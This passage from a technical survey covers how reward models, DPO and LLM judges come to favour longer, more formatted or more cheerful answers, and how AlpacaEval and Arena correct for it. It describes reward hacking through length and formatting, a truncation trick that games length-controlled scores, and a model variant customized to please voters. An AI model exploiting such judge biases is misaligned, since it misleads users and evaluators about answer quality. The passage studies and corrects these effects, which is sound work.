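Singhal and colleagues then tried to keep answers from getting longer during PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, or left long answers out of the updates. On WebGPT, the methods that worked reduced the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the starting average of 100. Penalizing length and leaving out long answers each failed in two of the three settings because the reward stopped rising. None of the resulting models beat ordinary PPO in the simulated comparisons.

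The preference data favor longer answers only modestly, since always picking the longer answer would match them just 56% to 63% of the time. The reward models favored length more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

The researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length gap. On Stack, this removed the correlation. The resulting chat model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on the balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

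The reward models' confidence during training suggests why balancing is not enough. They scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally, which means they had learned little about what made one better. When they confidently preferred one answer, it was usually the longer one, and this was also true of most of their confident mistakes. The reasons behind a close human judgment are harder to learn than length, especially from a few tens of thousands of pairs. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

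Reinforcement learning lengthens answers only when the reward favours length. The clearest evidence is a small side experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a brief refusal often scores well. The model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer.

Newer reward models also exaggerate patterns in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features and found that, on average, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but slightly negatively with people's choices. The correlations varied widely between features. For length alone, models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time.

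### How formatting gets into a chat model

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) followed formatting through the same stages. It measured seven patterns in winning and losing answers: length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks, emojis, links and an affirmative tone. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. When GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the averages were 325 and 239.

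Both people and GPT-4 favoured length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4 usually did so more strongly. Only GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links. The human and GPT-4 datasets contain different prompts and models, so part of the difference between the two judges may come from the answers they compared. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 pairs that were identical except for one pattern. With ties counted as half a win, it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.3% and the one with lists 75.8%. They did not run this test on people.

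They then tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started with a preference dataset without bold text or lists and added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. Bold text and lists were tested in separate training runs. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted version of otherwise identical answers.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
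|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 72,000 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted ones, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The two answers in each of these pairs differ only in formatting, and the same format is always preferred, so the reward model can learn nothing else from them. The same number of ordinary pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

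The preference then carried over to chat models. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training with any of the reward models. Each pattern increased most with the reward model biased toward it. Bold text and lists increased even with the reward model that had no formatted training examples, possibly because the researchers built it from the same Llama model, which had already been through preference training.

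Online training, in which the chat model repeatedly writes new answers for the reward model to score, made the problem worse. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much formatting as one trained offline on 60,000, and further rounds added more. In each round, the model can produce slightly more formatted answers and be rewarded for them. A team that sees bold text increase from version to version should therefore check the reward model directly, because it can be the cause even when the preference data contains few formatted examples.

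### Why DPO can exploit length

DPO trains the chat model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but it still lengthens answers. In Singhal and colleagues' three settings, DPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

The reason lies in how DPO scores an answer. Let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and q(y) the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. DPO uses the following quantity as the answer's reward, known as the implicit reward:

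r(y) = β · log[p(y) / q(y)]

The constant β controls how close the model stays to the reference. For a preferred answer W and a rejected answer L, training minimises −log σ(r(W) − r(L)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

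r(y) = β · Σ log[p(token) / q(token)]

This formula does not divide by the number of tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and every token in two answers has a log-ratio of 0.05. A 200-token answer then has a reward of 1, and a 400-token answer has a reward of 2. The gap of 1 implies a 73% chance that the longer answer is better, although both have the same log-ratio per token.

The preference data determines whether training favours longer answers. Summing log-ratios over tokens does not favour length by itself, since a longer answer would score lower if the log-ratios were negative. But if preferred answers are usually longer, the model can score them higher in many pairs by making the tokens of long answers slightly more likely. The answer could have ended where each of those tokens appears, so raising the token's probability lowers the probability of stopping there.

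In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones: 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. In one dialogue run, nearly all of this increase occurred in the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate also peaked then, while length kept growing.

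Park and colleagues traced the problem to answers unlike those in the training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the original preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers. Part of that correlation is expected in any model that has moved away from its reference. When a model samples its own tokens, the expected log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the sum of these log-ratios tends to grow with length. The doubling of answer length is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the correlation.

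### A penalty and an average

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge α for every token in the underlying reinforcement learning objective. Working this through to DPO gives:

loss = −log σ( r(W) − r(L) + α · [length(W) − length(L)] )

The plus sign is correct for this penalty. When the preferred answer is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from the pair. It has more to learn when the preferred answer is shorter. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mistakenly prints a minus, which would push the model towards longer answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies the method over several rounds of training, has the plus.

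With the penalty, answers were much shorter and the win rate at the same β did not change significantly. The benefit is larger when comparing models with the same average answer length. Penalised models with a loose β won close to 20% more often than ordinary DPO models with a tight β on dialogue, and close to 15% more often on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge, but a preference for longer answers can't explain a gap between models whose answers are equally long on average. The experiments cover one small model and two datasets with short answers, so the right α for a modern chat model is an open question.

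SimPO, a method by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), divides by length instead of charging for it. It also drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin γ:

loss = −log σ( β · log p(W) / length(W) − β · log p(L) / length(L) − γ )

Scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token, instead of the sum, removes the advantage that longer answers get from having more terms. The model can still learn that judges prefer fuller answers, because averaging does not remove that preference from the data.

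### Correcting the reward model

ODIN, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two outputs, one score for quality and one for length. The reward model learns to predict the judges' choices from the sum of the two scores. An extra term in the loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length as high as possible. The developer then discards the length score and trains the chat model on the quality score alone.

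Zhang and colleagues adapted this design to formatting by counting bold elements and list items instead of tokens. They compared it with deleting every pair that contained formatting, which removed 57% of their data. The last four columns of the table give accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better answer, after the researchers removed pairs in which only one answer had the formatting.

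| Training | Bold chosen | Lists chosen | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Two outputs removed nearly all of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Bold text is so rare that many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation meaningless, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs with bold text together and skipped the extra term elsewhere. Without this adjustment, the correction for bold text lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 98% to 84% or less.

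The scores of a reward model already in use can also be corrected for length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) treat each score as the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length to a large set of scored answers, then subtract the curve's value from each score. This requires no retraining or new labels, and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor.

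Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the RewardBench score by an average of 3.11 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. A flat penalty per character raised the score by 2.18 points on average. The paper's chart lists 3.11 as the result for the plain curve-fitting method, but one sentence in the text gives it as the result for a variant with an added penalty.

Huang and colleagues also trained chat models with DPO on pairs chosen using the original and the corrected rewards. The table gives the average answer length in characters for the two reward models, FsfairX and GRM.

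| Chat model and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Flat penalty | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 1967 | 2404 | 1989 | 1867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 1967 | 2438 | 1996 | 1858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 1521 | 2365 | 1491 | 1798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 1521 | 2106 | 1426 | 1780 |

Calibrating the rewards stopped Llama's answers from getting longer, but Gemma's still grew by 17% or 18%. The average score on eight standard benchmarks fell by 1.8 to 8.4 points with the original rewards and by 0.8 to 5.4 points with the calibrated ones. Preference training can therefore make a model give longer answers and win more comparisons while making it worse at mathematics or factual questions.

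ODIN and post-hoc calibration both assume that quality is, on average, unrelated to length. For prompts such as multi-step problems, where good answers tend to be longer, both methods remove some of the quality signal along with the bias. Huang and colleagues allow for this by using a constant to subtract only part of the curve, but someone still has to decide how much credit to give length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid that assumption by adding training examples. They take a pair in which neither answer has a given fault, have a model rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and keep the original preference. The reward model is then trained on pairs in which the padded answer loses. Its disagreement with people fell by 3.4 points on length but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists, because people like lists and the reward model had matched their preferences well before the correction. Zhang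 and colleagues found a side effect in the other direction, in which a reward model retrained against several other biases chose lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model it was built from. After any such correction, a developer should test the other style features too.

### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Most of these training experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024. They explain how lengthening happens, but they can't show how much of it remains in the leading models of 2026. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it acknowledged that the model was often too verbose and partly blamed trainers who preferred longer, more comprehensive-looking answers. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting. Two versions of a model with such a setting can differ in answer length simply because the default has changed, so a fair comparison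 should fix the setting or at least record it.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, usually where the user sees only a summary or nothing at all. Developers train this reasoning largely with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The reward depends on passing the check, not on a judge who may prefer longer answers. The reasoning can still grow much longer, because working through more steps or checking a result makes a correct answer more likely. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the outputs of its R1-Zero model grew steadily longer during such training.

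A judge who sees only the final answer can't reward hidden reasoning for looking thorough, but the reasoning can still affect the vote. It can make the answer more correct, which is a real gain. It can also make the user wait, and voters on SEAL Showdown favoured slower answers.

Anyone measuring answer length should count only the text that the judge saw. Providers often include hidden reasoning in the output token counts they report and charge for. By that count, a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens and answers in 100 would look extremely verbose, and a length correction would adjust its score for text that the judge never saw.

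## Correcting scores by regression

The usual correction for style leaves the answers and the votes as they are and changes the regression that turns votes into scores. That regression is normally the Bradley-Terry model. For a comparison between models A and B, with β as the strength of each model:

log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, so 0 means an even match. Fitting these strengths amounts to an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote is a row and each model is a column. The row has +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for all others.

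To correct for style, the analyst adds a column for each style feature. With length alone, the formula becomes:

log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ · z

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The regression estimates γ and the strengths together. γ is positive if models win more often than their strengths predict when they give the longer answer. Setting z to zero gives the predicted result for two answers of equal length.

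Suppose a new version wins 60% of its comparisons with the old one, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the extra length of its answers adds 0.25 to the log-odds in each comparison, subtracting that leaves 0.16, which is a corrected win rate of 54%.

The method only works if the relative length of the two answers varies from vote to vote. If a new version of a model always gave answers exactly twice as long as the old version's, and nobody had voted on any other model, no regression could separate the effect of length from that of quality. A public leaderboard has many models and prompts, so the relative length does vary.

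### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed prompts, and its baseline is a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, returns the probability that a model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression has three terms:

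log-odds(model m beats baseline b on prompt x) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh[(length_m − length_b) / s] + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x

The first term is the difference in strength. The second is the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ_m is a coefficient specific to model m. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so padding an answer that is already much longer than the other adds almost nothing. A lead of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995.

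The third term accounts for how hard it is to beat the baseline on a given prompt. For example, if the baseline is much better at coding than at other tasks, most models will do worse against it on coding prompts. The number d_x measures this difficulty, and ψ lets its effect differ between models. If difficult prompts also tend to get longer answers, a regression without this term could attribute the effect of difficulty to length.

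Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate each prompt's difficulty from the pooled results of more than 120 models. They then hold those estimates fixed and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change existing models' scores.

For the corrected score, they drop the length term, calculate the predicted win probability on each prompt and take the average:

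length-controlled win rate = average over x of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x]

As before, σ is the logistic function. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. But it is a prediction, because nobody has written the equal-length answers or shown them to the judge.

### Asking a model to be concise or verbose

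A simple test of the correction is to vary a model's verbosity through its prompt and see whether its score changes. Dubois and colleagues ran six models with their standard prompt, with an instruction to give as much detail as possible, and with one to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information.

| Model | Raw, standard | Raw, concise → verbose | Corrected, standard | Corrected, concise → verbose |
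|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0% | 22.9% → 64.3% | 50.0% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.7% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 9.4% → 23.2% | 30.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 9.2% → 24.4% | 25.3% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 7.4% → 12.8% | 19.3% | 15.8% → 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 2.0% → 2.9% | 5.9% | 4.5% → 6.8% |

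After correction, the gap between concise and verbose shrinks from 41 percentage points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and disappears for Mixtral. The correction has much less effect on the other models. Claude 2.1 still gains 12 points when it switches from concise to verbose, compared with 15 before correction, and the older GPT-4 gains 12 instead of 14.

Percentage points are a poor measure here, because the same change in log-odds produces more points near 50% than near 10%, and the correction moves these models' scores towards 50%. In log-odds, the correction removes about 78% of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo, 42% for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, a third for GPT-3.5 and none for Alpaca.

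With the standard prompt, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 both had raw scores of about 16%. Asking Claude for more detail put it almost nine points ahead. After correction, Claude was five points behind GPT-4 with the standard prompt and level with it when asked for more detail. A new version of a model that leads by five points in the length-controlled ranking could therefore owe its lead to a more verbose default.

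Part of the remaining gap may reflect better answers, since a request for detail can produce useful information as well as padding. The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each, because the judge scored the answers unedited and nobody checked what the extra text contained.

### Changes in the AlpacaEval ranking

Models with short answers gained most from the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained on preferences, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The largest losses in rank were among open models trained on preferences, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models' developers had exploited the judge's bias toward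 longer answers.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with human votes. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the raw win rate. The improvement narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The models ranged from very weak to the best of their time, and such a group is much easier to rank than two versions of one product.

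At the time, Arena's ranking was not corrected for length, so it still reflected human voters' preference for longer answers. Agreement with it therefore shows that correcting the judge's scores brought them closer to those voters' preferences.

The choice of judge also affects a corrected score. Mistral Large scored 32.7% with the usual GPT-4 Turbo judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself as judge. The five models in this test ranked in the same order with all three judges, but their scores differed too much to compare across judges.

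### Truncated answers and simpler corrections

Estimating a separate length coefficient for each model lets a developer cheat. The developer could cut the model's bad answers to a few characters and leave unchanged the good answers that are about as long as the baseline's. The short answers would all lose, the regression would attribute those losses to length, and the predicted win rate at equal length would be high.

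Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. Length control raised the altered answers' win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. To counter this, they added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength before it attributes them to length. The altered answers still scored 12.2% with the penalty, so length control did not fully prevent gaming. The trick would not have helped GPT-4 on the leaderboard, because its unaltered versions scored between 30% and 38%.

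The paper also compares length control with two simpler corrections that users had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate when its answer is shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Points gained by truncation | Correlation with Arena | Variation between concise, standard and verbose |
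|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |

The length-balanced score is the easiest to manipulate because half of it can depend on a few answers. If only ten of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, those ten count as much as the other 795. This also makes the score noisy for any model whose answers are nearly always longer or nearly always shorter than the baseline's.

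None of the three corrections deals with formatting. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include other features, such as lists, but the published score corrects only for length.

### Style control on Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group from which Chatbot Arena grew, applied the same idea to human votes. Users had been asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a Bradley-Terry regression with four added features:

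log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁ · length + γ₂ · lists + γ₃ · headings + γ₄ · bold

Each feature compares the counts in the two answers:

feature = normalize[(A − B) / (A + B)]

For length, A and B are the two answers' token counts. The formula depends only on their ratio, so 800 tokens against 400 gives 0.33 before normalization, as does 40 against 20. The same 20-token gap gives only 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens.

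The formula is less suitable for formatting, where one of the counts is often zero. One bold phrase against none gives 1, the highest possible value, and so do fifty against none. In such comparisons, the regression can't distinguish a model that emphasises one warning from a model that puts half its text in bold. When neither answer has any bold text, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it needs a rule for that case, such as counting it as no difference.

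Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models and has no term for prompt difficulty. Users write their own prompts, so most prompts have too few votes to estimate their difficulty.

The coefficients depend on which features are in the regression:

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
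| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The post does not define "normalize". It most likely means standardization, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, because LMSYS compares the coefficients with one another and explains that this requires a common scale. If so, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the log-odds of winning by 0.249, which turns an even match into a 56% chance of winning. Arena's points are log-odds multiplied by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), so the same advantage is equivalent to about 43 points.

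An answer that is one standard deviation ahead on all three markdown features gains about 13 points. If it is also one standard deviation ahead on length, it gains 56 points in total, which corresponds to a 58% chance of winning.

Applying these figures to a particular gap in length also requires the standard deviation of the feature. If it were 0.3, for instance, an answer twice as long as the other would be longer by 1.1 standard deviations on this feature and gain about 48 points. LMSYS published the votes and the style counts, so a team can calculate the actual standard deviation.

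The coefficient for lists is much larger when the regression leaves out length, 0.111 instead of 0.031. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so without a length term the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length. A team that controls only for markdown would therefore overestimate how much voters care about lists.

### Which models rose and fell

As on SEAL Showdown, several models can share a rank. The last two columns cover only prompts that Arena classes as hard.

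| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, no control | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
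| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 7 |

Five of these models shared sixth place before the correction. With both controls, they ranked 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th. Grok-2-mini fell furthest. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th overall and from 14th to 7th on hard prompts, and the top model stayed first.

LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the markdown effects "second order", which fairly describes the coefficients, but markdown matters more for some individual models than its coefficients suggest. With length controlled, adding markdown controls moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 10th and GPT-4o-mini from 8th to 11th. The size of a model's correction is the coefficient multiplied by the model's average difference from its rivals, so a model that formats nearly everything, or nearly nothing, can change rank even when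 the coefficient is small.

Because so many models are tied, ranks can exaggerate or hide a change in score. The post's introduction lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but it ranked 6th overall with and without the two controls. The corrected scores and their confidence intervals are a better basis than ranks for comparing two versions.

LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so the regression may count some real improvements, such as a worked explanation, as style. The group said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown.

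### Tone and emojis

By early 2025, new models on Arena had become noticeably more cheerful. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, adds emojis and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | With length and markdown | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
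| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headings | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length was still by far the strongest feature, with nearly the same coefficient as in 2024. Emojis had almost no effect once the regression included tone, so people seem to respond to the cheerful wording rather than the symbols. The coefficients for positive tones were larger when the regression left out length and markdown, which suggests that cheerful answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

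Each answer has exactly one tone, so the tone coefficients are meaningful only relative to one another. A rare tone can have a small standardized coefficient even if it makes a large difference when it occurs. This may be why the coefficient for very negative answers is so close to zero.

LMArena also published win rates by tone. Each cell shows how often answers with the row's tone beat answers with the column's tone.

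| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very negative** | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| **Negative** | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| **Neutral** | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| **Positive** | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| **Very positive** | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which the site takes as evidence that people prefer emotional expression to dry facts. But this is a raw win rate, which doesn't control for which model wrote each answer. Newer models were both more expressive and generally more capable, so part of the 64% must come from better answers. The regression does control for the model, and its coefficients for tone are small. The largest, for negative tone, is less than a fifth of the coefficient for length.

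The tone labels also mix manner with content. LMArena's example of a negative answer is condescending about a riddle and gets it wrong, concluding that a girl with three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, has seven sisters instead of one. A voter could reject that answer for its tone or its error. The example of a very negative answer bluntly but correctly tells the user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

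Very negative answers do surprisingly well against negative ones, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to insult them. A harsh reply to such a request follows the instruction, so controlling for tone would remove credit for doing what the user asked.

Controlling for tone, emojis, length and markdown lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. The Llama model had already caused a dispute that month. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. The public release was a different model, so its users could not count on getting what the voters had liked.

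LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. The votes it released that July included token and markdown counts for style control but no tone labels or emoji counts, which suggests that the standard correction still used only the original features. If so, a confident or friendly manner still counts towards a model's score. This matters because Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlook more errors in assertive answers.

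### When style control became the default

Style control began as an optional view. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, from shortly after Grok-3's release in February 2025, lists the plain rank first and the style-controlled rank beside it. Grok-3 is first in the plain ranking and third with style control. In April 2025, LMArena still treated the plain ranking as the overall one in its post on sentiment.

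By August 26, 2025, the style-controlled ranking had become the default. On that day, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site made an exception for its search leaderboard and set it to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently. The changelog begins on July 14, 2025, and doesn't mention the switch for text, so that switch probably happened between April and mid-July. The style-controlled ranking was still the default for text on October 28, 2026, according to LLM Reference's tracking page, *Chatbot Arena*.

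Anyone comparing an Arena score from early 2025 with a later one should therefore check that both come from the same kind of ranking, because a model's apparent gain or loss could be due to the new default. The check is easy, since Arena has released the history of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, with and without style control.

Arena made an exception for search, saying it would study the effects specific to search answers before controlling for them. Coefficients from general chat may not suit other products, so a team that evaluates a search assistant or a coding tool should estimate its own. For general text chat, LMArena (2025) found the coefficients fairly stable over time in an analysis that included votes from April to July 2025.

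### The public code

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is an open-source Python package for fitting these regressions. It replaced older code that the company had stopped maintaining, and LMArena uses it for its own leaderboards. It fits the plain Bradley-Terry model and a version with added variables, which the site uses for style control.

The short example in the package's instructions fits only the plain model, so someone who copies it gets an uncorrected ranking. There is a separate example for style control. The plain fit, on 140,000 conversations from 2025, does give a sense of scale:

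| Place | Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1098 | 1082–1114 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 |
| 4 | o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 |
| 9 | Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1067 | 1059–1075 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055–1067 |

Second and tenth place are 37 points apart. Based on the length coefficient from April 2025, one standard deviation of extra length is worth about 41 points on the same scale, again assuming that LMArena standardized the feature. Differences in length could therefore account for most of the order below first place. The confidence intervals don't reflect this, because they measure only the uncertainty from a limited number of votes. More votes would narrow the intervals without removing the effect of length.

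The package also includes two changes that Arena made in July 2025. The first gives more weight to less frequent comparisons, so that new and retired models count fairly. The second computes confidence intervals with a single formula instead of refitting the model on many resampled sets of votes. Arena says that the new code runs more than 30 times faster than the old. It warned that the reweighting would widen the intervals and produce more ties, so a model's rank could change that month without any change in how people voted.

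### Corrections for position and earlier replies

The same method can correct for advantages unrelated to an answer's style. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of single-model chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It found two new biases in the votes from these comparisons. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

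On May 12, 2026, Arena started to count these votes and added a term for each bias to the regressions for text, vision, search and documents. It gives the names of the two features but no formula. The natural way to write them is:

log-odds(left wins) = β_left − β_right + style terms + δ · direct + ω · same

Here "direct" is 1 for a comparison that began as a chat with one model and 0 otherwise, so δ is the advantage of being on the left in such comparisons. "Same" is 1 if only the left model shares a company with the earlier replies, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. Setting both features to zero gives the expected result without either advantage.

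LMArena found an earlier sign of the second bias in 2025. Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation, when they continued from another model's reply, but the drop was smaller if that reply came from a Gemini model. Models may be better at continuing in their own family's style, or users who liked the earlier replies may want more of the same. The regression removes the average advantage without identifying the cause. Scale AI includes a similar term for the model a user was already talking to.

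The new terms don't correct for every effect of the new votes. Comparisons that start in an ongoing chat involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding, so a model that is good at coding could rise after May 2026 because the mix of prompts changed. These comparisons also contain no ties, because Arena discards the votes that users skip. Arena also said it would gradually add votes from March to May, so scores for models from that period could shift after they were first published. A fair comparison of two versions would take both scores from the same day's leaderboard.

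Arena's changelog lists no further correction for style or voting bias on the text leaderboard up to October 26, 2026.

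## Comparing answers of equal length or rewritten style

Regression only predicts how a judge would vote on two equally long answers. A tester can instead have a judge compare such answers, by pairing each answer with one of similar length, giving both models the same word limit, or rewriting the finished answers. All three methods need new judgments, and each can change something besides style.

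### Matching each answer with a reference of similar length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five reference answers to each prompt instead of one. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. These references already exist, and the judge compares each of a model's answers only with the reference in the same length range, so testing a model takes 805 judgments, as many as on AlpacaEval.

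The next table shows how each set of references did against AlpacaEval's original baseline, which averages 364 words.

| Reference range | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
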